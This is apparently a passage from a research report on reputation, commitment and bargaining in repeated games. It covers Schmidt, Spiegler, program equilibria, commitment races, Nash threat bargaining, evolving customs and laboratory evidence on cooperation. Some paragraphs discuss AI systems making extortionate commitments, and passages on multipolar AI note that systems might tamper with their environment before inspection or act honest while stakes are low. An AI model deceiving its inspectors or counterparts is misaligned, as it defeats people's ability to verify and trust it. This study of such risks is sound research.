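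Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, asked when a player can be sure of benefiting from a reputation against a long-lived opponent. One requirement is that their interests conflict, meaning that the action the player would most like to commit to holds the opponent to its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that can be forced on it. Refusing all demands meets this requirement, because the threatener can then do no better than make none. An opponent already held to its minmax payoff cannot be punished further, so it has no reason to depart from its best response.

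The guarantee can fail where interests largely coincide. Schmidt gives an example in which a player always takes the action she would like to commit to, and the opponent's best response would earn her 10 a round. In one equilibrium, she averages 9.5 because the opponent gives the best response in only 19 of every 20 rounds, fearing that departing from this pattern might lead to something worse.

The target must also be much more patient than the threatener. A test that loses the threatener 4 now is worthwhile only if it may lead to an income of 1 a round, starting within eight rounds at δ = 0.9 or within 320 at δ = 0.99. A more patient threatener may therefore keep testing for longer, so the target can be sure of profiting from its reputation only if it cares still more about the distant future. Schmidt reports that this guarantee can fail if the two sides' patience is too similar.

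This explains how the same stakes can produce thresholds as different as 0.96 and 0.00032.

| What the threatener expects of an uncommitted target | Belief in commitment that deters a test (g = 1, c = 4) |
|---|---|
| They meet only once | 0.20 |
| It yields at once and for good, threatener's δ = 0.99 | 0.96 |
| It imitates a committed target, five rounds left | 0.00032 |

The high figure applies when the threatener is patient and the target gives up immediately, so almost all the deterrence has to come from targets that are committed. The low figure applies when the target has enough at stake to behave as if it were committed. Kreps and Wilson show where the boundary between these cases lies for a monopolist that discounts future payoffs. If its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), or one third when a = 2, even a permanent end to entry would not make up for the loss from one fight. An uncommitted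 monopolist then acquiesces to the first entrant, and the threshold for an entrant who appears only once returns to b. If such a monopolist faced a single patient entrant, the high thresholds would apply.

How credible a commitment must be depends on the target. A target that can bear the consequences of holding out needs very little credibility, while one that everyone expects to give in needs its commitment to be almost certain. A concession does the most harm when it changes others' expectations by showing that the target will not hold out.

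### Threats that must be tested

In most of these models, nobody tests a successful threat. Spiegler (2005), in *Testing threats in repeated games*, instead required that a player who gives up an immediate gain for fear of punishment must at some point have taken that gain in the same situation and seen what happened. This requirement suits leaders who have to justify themselves to an audience. If a government tells voters it is holding back because of a rival's threat, they can ask how it knows the threat is real.

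Spiegler's main example is the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but mutual aggression is worst for both.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium with tests, play goes as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | C | D | C | C | C |
| Player 2 | D | C | D | C | C |

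Player 2 defects in round 1 to see whether player 1 will retaliate. Player 1 retaliates in round 2, which also tests player 2, who retaliates in round 3. These early defections make cooperation possible by letting each player see the other carry out its threat, and both cooperate from round 4 onwards.

The tests require players to knowingly do something that isn't optimal given what they believe. The concept therefore describes people who need evidence they can show to others, and it is a poor guide to players who already trust their own predictions. It also excludes some implausible equilibria. Spiegler proved that if the single-round game has only one equilibrium, and every other outcome is worse for both players, they will repeat that equilibrium. In a thermostat game with two prisoners, both would set their dials to 30 forever, because neither could demonstrate a threat that justified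 a hotter setting.

But in some games, testing can prevent lasting cooperation. Suppose both players in Chicken follow a norm of reciprocity, so that a player who has just cooperated always copies the other's last move. At some point both will defect in the same round. Each would have done better to give way then, so each must justify defecting by pointing to a threat, which needs its own test. These tests lead to more clashes, so cooperation can never last. Under the same norm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection needs no justification, because defecting is each player's best response. Spiegler gives an example in which two reciprocating players finish their tests in five rounds and cooperate from then on.

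### Programs that read each other

If doubt about future behaviour causes these problems, a binding and visible commitment might remove them. In *program games*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before choosing a move. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes his solution to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This is a *program equilibrium*, and it doesn't require a second round, a reputation or a decision about whether to punish.

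It is also brittle. If two programs behave identically but one has an extra space in its code, both defect. Two players who had not agreed on the exact text beforehand would almost never cooperate.

More robust versions respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. In 2014 LaVictoire and colleagues designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, and in 2019 Critch extended the idea to programs with limited computing time. Oesterheld's 2019 design needs no proofs. It cooperates automatically with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating, after about 20 steps on average, and each earlier simulation then copies that cooperation. Against this design,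 a program that always defects gets 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for one that always cooperates.

All these programs depend on the code determining the action. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that must each press a button. One robot may read the other's program and still not know whether the program's output controls the finger that presses the button.

The ability to commit does not favour cooperation over extortion, since it can also make an empty threat credible, as in the earlier threat game. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) study irrevocable commitments that can depend on the other players' commitments.

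A target could try to protect itself by committing to refuse, but this works only if it commits first. Otherwise, the threatener may already have committed to punishing that refusal. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the sealed letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate normally deters an attack. But suppose an enemy who can read the letter has already committed to attack if it orders retaliation. The prime minister must then either provoke a strike or give up the deterrent.

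This already matters for *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money automatically. Others can usually read their code. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two designs for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that arrived, and so lose a deposit. The other is immune to such commitments, regardless of the order in which the parties make them. So the rules of an interaction can sometimes prevent this kind of extortion, although checking whether they do is computationally intractable in general.

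### Commitments made in haste

If moving first is an advantage, everyone has a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay on a web forum, describes how this may lead agents who care only about consequences to commit before they have learned much about each other or thought carefully about what to demand. Such agents will give in to a commitment that another has already made, so each wants to commit first. Two agents who commit without knowing of each other's choice can lock themselves into a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid.

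Spiegler's Chicken payoffs give an idea of how much players lose if "defect" now means committing to fight unless the other side gives way. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player commits with probability one half, so both commit in a quarter of cases and get 0. The average payoff is 2.5, although each would get 4 if neither committed.

Good intentions aren't enough to prevent this. The essay gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A can have up to 5 while B has 10, and each further unit for A costs B 2 units. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution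 gives each about 6.7. If B is committed to the Nash solution and A to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each sees the other's claim as extortion, and they fight.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. According to the essay, however, the pressure to commit early applies before they have done that thinking. This is plausible for agents who believe that others are watching them and will respond to whatever they do first. It is less plausible for agents who can make conditional commitments, since they can commit now and stay flexible.

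The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests one such condition. A player commits to carry out a threat only if the other refuses a specified split, chosen so that both do better than they would expect from the Chicken game. In the example, committing to fight only if the other player rejects the 4, 4 outcome beats an expected payoff of 2.5. But this too fails if the two players specify different splits.

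The agenda also describes *surrogate goals*, which limit the harm when a threat is carried out. A target credibly adopts an additional goal that it does not care about and that is slightly easier to threaten, so a rational threatener threatens that goal instead. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses nothing it values. This works only if the target responds to threats against the surrogate as it would to threats against its real interests, and the threatener believes that it will.

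*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) puts these possibilities into one framework. Before two AI systems bargain, each can commit fully, commit only to some constraints, wait and prepare, or open and close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. One sample program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. An agent can also commit early to a general principle, such as impartiality, and leave the details until it knows more, which removes some of the pressure to choose a precise demand quickly.

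The framework does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so they can still lock in incompatible demands. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible, and it doesn't explicitly model reputation because only two agents interact. It helps show which commitments an agent might want, but not how the other agent would come to believe them.

### Verifying a commitment

In the hardest case, where the threatener has δ = 0.99 and expects any uncommitted target to yield for good, the target must convince the threatener that the odds of commitment are at least 25 to 1 to meet the testing threshold. If the threatener starts at even odds, a check that always recognises real commitments must wrongly approve no more than 4% of false ones. If the threatener starts by thinking that only one target in ten is committed, that limit falls to about 0.4%. A far less reliable check would be enough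 for a target that would hold out anyway.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways advanced AI systems might provide such evidence and finds a serious weakness in each. Reading source code works for compact, transparent programs, but current systems are shaped by huge amounts of training and may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. An AI system can also set something up in its environment before it allows inspection. A much more powerful arbitrator might be able to check everyone's intentions, but building and running it could cost more than the agreements are worth. A simple automatic device is easier to verify, but it can't represent a complicated agreement and may go off by mistake, as false alarms that nearly led to nuclear launches suggest.

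One reader of the survey proposed that two systems could give each other copies of themselves, and each could run the other's copy in invented situations, including some where the copy would gain from betrayal. This would test a commitment without the cost c of a real test, and nobody would have to interpret a neural network. Its value depends on whether the copy behaves in an invented situation as the original would in a real one. DiGiovanni lists other capabilities that AI systems might develop for this purpose, including interpretability tools and training that gives a successor a surrogate goal.

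A record of kept promises is weaker evidence when the stakes are rising. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, most agents would behave honestly while little depends on it, whatever they intended to do later. The same kind of imitation sustains the monopolist's reputation, and the observer here is in the entrant's position. Another reader replied that the effect limits itself, because if observers ignored honesty in small matters, fewer dishonest agents would imitate it and it would become informative again.

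The survey also argues that threats may be harder to verify than promises. Checking a commitment usually takes some effort from the other party. A partner in a mutually beneficial agreement has reason to make that effort, but the target of a threat may do better not to look. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since they can make a threat obvious without the target's help. In DiGiovanni's model, either side can close its information channel, so a threatener may also avoid learning that a target has committed to refuse. Each side hopes that the other will then see no point in committing. If both are wrong, they end up with incompatible commitments.

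## Whether a bargained division lasts

Players who cooperate must usually agree on how to divide the gains. Two states that share a river, for example, must decide how much water each may take. A division can break down even when nobody wants to end cooperation, because one side may threaten to end it to get better terms. Whether the division lasts depends on what each side can get by refusing, and on how giving way now affects later divisions.

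### How threats determine the split

In 1953 John Nash proposed a theory of how threats affect a bargain. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) summarises it as a game with two stages. In the first, each player chooses a threat, and the payoffs if both carried out their threats form the *disagreement point*. In the second, the players divide the surplus by the Nash bargaining solution, measuring each side's gain from the disagreement point. Each player anticipates this division and chooses the threat that leads to the best final share, given the other's threat. The threats determine the split even though nobody carries them out in equilibrium.

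Suppose two players, A and B, can share 10 a round, and each gets 0 without an agreement. They then split it 5 each. Now suppose A can threaten to harm B, and carrying out the threat would lower A's payoff by 1 and B's by 4, as in the earlier threat game. The disagreement point becomes −1 for A and −4 for B. The pair now gains 15 by agreeing, and an equal split of that gain gives each player 7.5 more than at the disagreement point, so A ends up with 6.5 and B with 3.5.

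If harming B lowered A's own payoff by 5, the threat would reduce A's share to 4.5, so A would not make it. When the players can divide the surplus in any proportion, a threat improves a player's terms only if it would hurt the other player more than the one making it. This is consistent with Schelling's view that such a threat need not hurt the target more to be believable. Nash assumes that the players would carry out their threats and asks what the threats are worth.

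### Why enforceable contracts matter

In a repeated game, players need not be committed to their threats, and the folk theorem allows almost any efficient split. Abreu and Pearce asked whether a small doubt about the other player could restore Nash's prediction. In their model, two equally patient players interact every round while they bargain. Either can accept the other's offer at any time, and an enforceable contract then fixes both players' payoffs for good. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type. In the simplest version, a stubborn player announces a demand, never accepts less, and takes the same action until the other side gives in. Ordinary players imitate stubborn ones, and a war of attrition follows.

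During this war, each ordinary player concedes at a rate that leaves the other just willing to wait. Let r be the rate at which the players discount future payoffs, which is near 0 for patient players. Suppose A demands 6.5 and harms B while waiting, and B demands 5. By waiting, B gets −4 a round instead of the 3.5 on offer, a loss of 7.5. If A conceded, B would gain 1.5 a round. To keep B willing to wait, A must therefore concede at a rate of r × 7.5/1.5 = 5r. B needs to concede at a rate of only r × 6/1.5 = 4r, because A loses less by waiting, 6 a round.

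The higher rate helps A. An ordinary A would probably have conceded early, so A's continued refusal is stronger evidence of stubbornness than B's, and A's reputation grows faster. But a player who becomes certain that the other is stubborn gives up at once, so in equilibrium both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. B makes up the difference by sometimes conceding at the start. If each player has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stubborn when the contest begins, B concedes immediately 75% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, B does so 94% of the time.

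Demanding more weakens B's position. If B demands 8 instead of 5, A concedes at a rate of 1.67r and B at 0.67r. If each player has a one in a thousand chance of never backing down, B concedes immediately 98% of the time.

Abreu and Pearce proved that as the chance that each player is stubborn shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium payoffs approach those in Nash's theory. The result requires that one of the possible stubborn types on each side makes Nash's demand and uses Nash's threat, and that neither side is vastly more likely than the other to be stubborn. It also holds for impatient players, and Abreu and Pearce extended it to stubborn types who change their demands over time.

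The contracts are essential to this result because a player who accepts an offer knows what share they will get. Without contracts, two players who stop pretending to be stubborn are back in the ordinary repeated game with all its equilibria, and neither can guarantee the other any share of the future. Abreu and Pearce cite a 2000 result by Chan in which a folk theorem still holds despite small doubts about one of two equally patient players. So when only repetition enforces an agreement, reputation generally does not select a particular division. The players' shared expectations have to select it, and a player who wants better terms has a reason to try to change those expectations.

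Even with contracts, Nash's division may depend on how each player interprets the other's refusal to concede. *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) drops the assumption that stubborn players announce what type they are. In one example, two players divide a surplus of 2, and each may be a tough type who never accepts less than 1. If this is the only stubborn type, two ordinary players always get 1 each. Wolitzky then adds a soft type who acts like the tough one but gives in after a random delay. A player who refuses to concede now probably looks soft, so the opponent waits. If only one in ten stubborn players is tough, any split that gives each side more than 0.1 is possible in equilibrium.

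### A longer future can mean a longer dispute

Players must settle on a division before they can enforce it. Fearon's (1998) *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* combines the two problems in a model of two states. The states first choose between two deals, each favouring a different state. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers, and both lose the benefits of cooperation until one concedes. The chosen deal then sets the payoffs from cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which the states play under the grim trigger.

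A deal that gives a state a share z of the benefits is worth keeping for that state if

rΔ ≤ ln((a + c)/(a − z)).

Here Δ is how long the state can cheat before the other responds, a is its payoff while cheating, and c is its loss when neither cooperates. The condition must hold for both states. If x and y are state 1's shares under the two deals, and neither state concedes at the outset, the expected delay before agreement is

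(x − y)/(r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y))).

Suppose that each deal gives one state the whole benefit, that a is 2 and that both states have c = 5.

| Annual discount rate | Longest undetected cheating that both deals can survive | Expected delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 25 years | 2 years |
| 1% | 125 years | 10 years |

Cutting the discount rate to a tenth of its value lets the deals hold even when defections take ten times as long to detect, but it also makes the dispute over who gets the better deal last ten times as long. A patient state puts more value on the many years it would have the better deal, and it loses less by waiting one more year. Each state is indifferent between holding out and conceding immediately, so on average the wait leaves neither better off than if it had accepted the worse deal on the first day.

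These delays occur in the slowest equilibrium, and in others one state is likely to concede at once. Fearon also acknowledges that allowing only two deals is restrictive. If the states could offer any compromise and knew each other's payoffs, standard models predict immediate agreement at any discount rate. If they are unsure of each other's payoffs, more patient states still take longer to agree in some equilibria, but not in others. Where they do take longer, it is because a strong state shows its strength by waiting, and it must wait longer when delay does it less harm.

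The enforcement condition also shows which divisions are fragile. If the states are otherwise alike, the one with the smaller share has more reason to cheat, so an equal split is the easiest to sustain. In the example with a 10% discount rate, an equal split could survive about 15 years of undetected cheating, compared with 12.5 for the most unequal one. A state that loses less without cooperation is less willing to accept a poor deal. If power shifts later, a state may threaten to stop cooperating unless the others improve its terms. If cooperation stops, the states face the same contest over terms as before.

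### When a concession sets a precedent

In Fearon's model, the states choose a deal once. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* considers two players who divide one unit of a good in every period, and each division may affect the next.

1. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small amount c to commit to a share of at least one half.
2. If only one player commits, that player gets the share it demanded and the other gets the rest.
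3. If both commit to one half, each gets half. If both commit and their demands exceed the whole, neither gets anything.
4. If both stay flexible, they follow the *status quo*, which is the last division that succeeded.

Each extra unit of the good is worth less to a player than the last, so an equal split gives the highest total payoff. For instance, if a player's payoff is the square root of its share, an equal split gives each player 0.71, for a total of 1.41, compared with a total of 1 if one player takes everything.

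Suppose first that precedent has no effect, so that the status quo does not depend on what the players do. Nobody then commits to half. A player whose status quo share is at least half does better by staying flexible, which yields at least as much and saves c. The other player therefore never faces a commitment to half. Any larger commitment by the opponent would conflict with any demand it made itself, so if it commits at all, it may as well demand everything. The players' total payoff cannot exceed 1 in any equilibrium where their strategies depend only on the current status quo.

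When each successful division becomes the status quo, a player has a reason to resist. Suppose the status quo is an equal split and B demands everything. If A is flexible, it gets nothing now and its status quo share falls to zero, so its future payoffs are also zero in the equilibria the paper constructs. If A has committed to half, the demands conflict and both players lose that period's good, but the equal split remains the status quo. With square-root payoffs, a discount factor of 0.99 and c = 0.01, A's average payoff from that period onwards is 0.69 if it resists and 0 if it gives way.

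But A would not commit in every period. If B always committed to half, A could avoid the commitment cost c by staying flexible, and if A were often flexible, B would gain by demanding everything. So both players randomise. With the same numbers, each commits to half in 97.6% of periods, demands everything about once in 7,000 periods, and stays flexible in the rest. The average payoff is 0.697, close to the 0.707 they would get from equal splits without commitment costs.

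The paper's main theorem is that such equilibria exist whenever the players are patient enough and lose little enough by committing. The players divide the good equally in almost all periods, starting from any status quo that gives both of them something. The equilibria are also nearly renegotiation-proof. Even after one player has lost everything, the players could not both gain much by starting afresh, because very little of the good is being wasted and the winner would have to give up what it had won.

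The theorem does not rule out other, less equal equilibria. The equal split also ends eventually, because one player will be flexible in a period when the other demands everything. With the numbers above, this happens about once in 150,000 periods, so it has almost no effect on the players' expected payoffs.

In this model, a single concession is ruinous because it changes what the players get when neither insists on a share. It has this effect even though nobody learns anything new about anyone's character.

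### Claims that the other side cannot see clearly

A player can defend a division only if it can tell when the other side has taken too much. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, gives the example of an installation on disputed territory that may be civilian or military. In the model, a claimant takes a share of a surplus of 1. The responder sees only a noisy signal of the claim, and either accepts the claim or starts a conflict that leaves both with 0.

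In a single round, the responder cannot accept every claim, because the claimant would then take more than the whole surplus. In the best equilibrium for both players, the claimant takes exactly the whole surplus. The responder gets 0 whether or not it accepts, and it accepts only if the signal is low enough. Some conflicts therefore occur even though both sides know each other's preferences. If the errors in the signal are normally distributed, the responder accepts 70% of the time when their standard deviation is half the surplus, and 38% of the time when it equals the whole surplus.

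Repeating the game can support a fairer division if both sides see the signal and it is informative enough. The claimant takes less than everything, and the responder rejects the claim whenever the signal crosses an agreed line. But the responder now has something to lose from conflict and would prefer to accept. The rule therefore needs a second threat, that the players may switch to permanent conflict if the responder accepts a claim after the signal crosses the line. Tolerating one apparent breach can then end the arrangement, and the argument's fourth premise holds here because the players have built it into the rule.

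If only the responder sees the signal, the claimant cannot tell whether the responder has tolerated a crossing. Under a large class of strategies, the responder then cannot deter the claimant from taking everything, although patient players can make conflict rare.

Even a rare conflict may end the relationship. In a version of the game where a rejection leads to permanent conflict, the probability that the players are in conflict approaches 1 over time. If the chance of a rejection were 1% each period, conflict would be more likely than not after 69 periods.

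### Bargaining again after a breach

Players who negotiated a division can usually negotiate again after someone breaks it. Miller and Watson (2013) analyse this renegotiation in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*.

In a *contractual equilibrium*, the players negotiate at the start of every round and can pay each other money. If they agree, they choose the best joint payoff they can sustain and share the gain from agreeing in proportion to their bargaining power. If they disagree, they make no payments and follow a fallback plan, which can depend on who deviated. The players therefore punish a deviator with worse terms, and cooperation can continue.

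Miller and Watson illustrate the method with a Prisoner's Dilemma in an earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*. Under this method, with the standard payoffs, equal bargaining power and a discount factor of 0.9, if A defects once and gains 2, the players negotiate a payment to B at the start of the next round.

- **If they agree,** A pays 15 and both cooperate from then on.
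- **If they disagree,** A must cooperate while B defects in that round. If A does this, the agreed payment in the next round will be about 13.9. If A defects instead, it will be 15 again.

If A and B agree, A keeps 15 of the 30 that permanent cooperation is worth, and B gets 45. If they don't, A gets 14.5 and B gets 44.5. Agreeing avoids a drop in their total payoff for the round from 6 to 5, and the payment splits this saving of 1 equally, so they agree at once. Discounted to the round in which A defects, the payment is worth 13.5, far more than the gain of 2 from defecting.

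This works because disagreement is inefficient, so the players can gain from a deal, and because disagreement is worse for A than for B. Miller and Watson also assume that the fallback plan does not depend on who made the last offer or what it was. Otherwise the players could use the plan to punish hard bargaining, and bargaining power would mean little. The theory still requires both players to expect that they would follow the plan if talks failed.

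Bargaining power can keep even very patient players from reaching the best joint payoff. In *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, Miller and Watson (2023) apply the theory to an employer who rewards a worker's effort with bonuses. An employer with more bargaining power can negotiate the bonus down after the worker has made the effort. The worker foresees this and works less, so increasing the employer's bargaining power can reduce what the two produce together.

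### Divisions that become customary

Many divisions are customs that a whole population follows, such as the share of a crop that goes to the landlord. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) reviews models of how such customs form and change. In these models, people know only a sample of what others have done, and they usually choose the best reply to it. Occasionally someone does something different, by mistake or as an experiment.

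In Young's 1993 model of bargaining, members of two groups meet in pairs and each demands a share of, say, 100. If the demands add up to no more than 100, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the custom is 50–50, but a fraction p of the opponents in a player's sample demanded 60. Demanding 50 yields 50(1 − p) on average, while demanding 40 yields 40 for certain, so the player lowers the demand only if p is above 20%. In a sample of ten, the player still demands 50 after seeing one demand for 60, is indifferent after seeing two, and switches to 40 after seeing three.

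One player's retreat to 40 does not change the custom. The other group's members will not regularly demand 60 until more than five sixths of the opponents in their samples have demanded 40. But if many players see samples with three or more high demands, enough of them can retreat to make 60–40 the new custom.

Unequal customs are easier to upset because the better-off side has more to lose from a clash and gives up a smaller fraction of its share by yielding.

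| Custom | Fraction of opponents who must demand 10 more before the better-off side yields |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 20% |
| 60–40 | 17% |
| 70–30 | 14% |
| 80–20 | 12.5% |

Young showed that when mistakes are rare and both groups see equally large samples, the population in the very long run spends almost all its time near the Nash bargaining solution, which here is 50–50. The players do not need to know anything about that solution or each other's payoffs. But a population can keep an unequal custom for generations before enough deviations coincide to end it. Young notes that customary shares often persist for years despite changing economic conditions, and that customs tend to change suddenly when they do change.

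The same tendency appears when both sides must name the same arrangement to get anything. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) uses the example of property in marriage. Joint ownership gives each partner 3, while sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the other partner 1. If husbands own everything, women do better by proposing joint ownership once more than a quarter of men propose it. Under joint ownership, either side does better by proposing to own everything only once more than three eighths of the other side propose to give it to them. Similarly, *Conventional Contracts* (Young, 1998) finds that efficient contracts that give neither side an extreme payoff tend to prevail in the long run.

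This explanation is odd because the unequal custom breaks down when men propose an arrangement that would make them worse off. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, assumed instead that people deviate only towards arrangements that would benefit them. In the marriage example, women would then have to start the change, and men would give way only once more than five eighths of women proposed joint ownership. Women, in turn, would give up joint ownership only once more than three quarters of men demanded sole ownership. The equal custom is still more stable, but both are much harder to overturn than when people deviate at random. In other games, the same assumption can change which custom prevails in the long run.

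The experiment in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* supports this assumption. Subjects tended to deviate in directions that could benefit them, and their deviations depended on the payoffs. They did not know their opponents' possible payoffs, so a concern for fairness could not explain their choices. Together with the theory, the results suggest that an egalitarian division is the most likely long-run custom, although the sessions were too short to show whether such a custom would form and last.

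## Evidence from people, firms and states

Laboratory experiments can test the argument about a single defection fairly directly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees what each player does after the first defection. In the usual design, pairs of subjects play the Prisoner's Dilemma for money, and a random draw after each round decides whether they play another. The probability of another round acts as the discount factor δ. When one game ends, each subject usually starts another with a different partner, so subjects can learn from experience.

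### When people cooperate

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They looked mainly at the first round of each game, before either player had seen the other's choice.

| Can the threat of punishment sustain cooperation? | Cooperation in a subject's first game | In the seventh game |
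|---|---|---|
| No, cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% |
| Yes, cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% |
| Yes, and cooperating is the better choice even against an opponent as likely to defect always as to play the grim trigger | 54% | 56% |

The first row supports the premise that people follow a cooperative rule because they expect breaking it to bring a costly response. When punishment could not deter defection, most subjects soon stopped cooperating. In a 2012 experiment by Reuben and Suetens, reviewed by Dal Bó and Fréchette, players chose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated more if the game might continue.

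Self-interest may not fully explain cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between altruism and cooperation in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. But *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* reports pre-registered experiments in which groups of only prosocial people sustained high levels of cooperation. Prosocial people may do more to sustain cooperation when grouped together than when scattered among selfish players.

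In the second row, about half of the subjects still opened with defection in games where patient players could have cooperated, so an effective threat is not enough to ensure cooperation. Cooperation became common only where it was worthwhile even for a player who was quite unsure of the other. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile if the other player is at least 6% likely to follow the grim trigger rather than always defect. At δ = 0.6, the chance must be at least 50%.

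A defection can also affect people who had no part in it. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their partner in the previous game had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that these early experiences could lead to very different long-run behaviour when people are nearly undecided about whether to cooperate.

### What follows the first defection

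To learn how people respond to a defection, researchers have to infer a whole strategy from the few moves they see. If two subjects cooperate throughout, their moves fit both the grim trigger and unconditional cooperation. Researchers therefore either estimate which mix of strategies best explains all the games a group played or ask subjects to specify a strategy in advance.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found by either method that always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for most behaviour when players could see each other's moves perfectly. These three made up at least 70% of strategies in 11 of 17 versions of the game. Win-stay, lose-shift, which does well in some evolutionary models, was never common.

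People use both the unforgiving grim trigger and the milder tit-for-tat, and neither is clearly more common. When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects for their strategies in a game with δ = 0.75 and little temptation to defect, 35% chose the grim trigger and 30% chose tit-for-tat. In a game with δ = 0.9 and much more temptation, the shares were 17% and 39%. A single deliberate defection therefore ends cooperation for good with some partners and interrupts it briefly with others.

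People respond differently to a defection when it might be an accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects play repeated games with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In most versions, the computer sometimes reversed a player's move, and the other player saw the resulting move but not the intended one. The table covers the games in which cooperating gave the other player four times what the cooperator gave up.

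| Chance that a move is reversed | Cooperated again after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after starting to punish | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

With a 1/16 chance of error, subjects were much more tolerant and cooperated about as much overall as without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

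This was often a sensible inference, but how sensible depended heavily on the partner's earlier moves. In the version with the most errors, an estimated 23% of subjects always tried to defect. If everyone else always tried to cooperate, a first-round defection would come from a constant defector about two times in three. But if a partner cooperated in the first two rounds and defected in the third, the chance that they were a constant defector would be only about 4%.

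Tolerance also depended on how much players could gain from continued cooperation. When the benefit of cooperating was only 1.5 times its cost, cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and fewer than a third of subjects left the first defection unpunished. When the benefit was at least twice the cost, about two thirds did.

Many subjects who let one defection pass did not forgive several in a row. When the benefit was twice the cost, the most common strategies were versions of the grim trigger that defected forever after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection. An estimated 46% of subjects used one of these. Once they had begun to punish, subjects in this version of the game returned to cooperation only 18% of the time.

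FORRT's replication database lists one replication of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classes it as successful because it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. That supports the effect tested, but it does not confirm every estimate of who used which strategy, and a reanalysis by Bigoni and colleagues changed some of those estimates.

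Forgiveness seems to be harder when players don't know what the other has seen. In an experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, signals about the other player's move were wrong 10% of the time. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, subjects were equally slow to start punishing whether the signals were public or private, but they were less likely to return to cooperation afterwards when the signals were private. Even so, 61% of subjects with private signals cooperated in the first round of later games, compared with 73% of those with public signals.

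Dal Bó and Fréchette also describe a test of renegotiation by Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti. Pairs of subjects worked on a joint project and could discuss what to do, but each saw only whether the project succeeded, not how much effort the other had made. In one version, theory predicted that players who would renegotiate harsh punishments could sustain only medium effort, but subjects rarely chose medium effort. Among those who cooperated, however, forgiving strategies were more common in the versions where the theory predicted short punishments. So the possibility of renegotiation may make punishments milder without lowering the level of cooperation people attempt.

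### Defection among strangers

In larger groups, the injured player may not know whom to punish. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, divided 160 subjects into groups of four and paired the members of each group at random every round. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the victim 5. After each round, there was a 95% chance of another.

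| What subjects could see or do | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only the moves in their own pair | 59.5% |
| See everyone's moves, but not who made them | 58.6% |
| See only the moves in their own pair, and pay 5 points to take 10 from their partner | 74.2% |
| See everyone's moves and who made them | 81.5% |

In the first version, players can sustain cooperation with the contagion strategy, which subjects partly followed. After a partner defected, the average subject's chance of cooperating fell by roughly 43 to 55 percentage points and was still that low more than five rounds later. But about 40% of actions did not fit the strategy, so in some groups defection spread more slowly than it would have if everyone had followed it.

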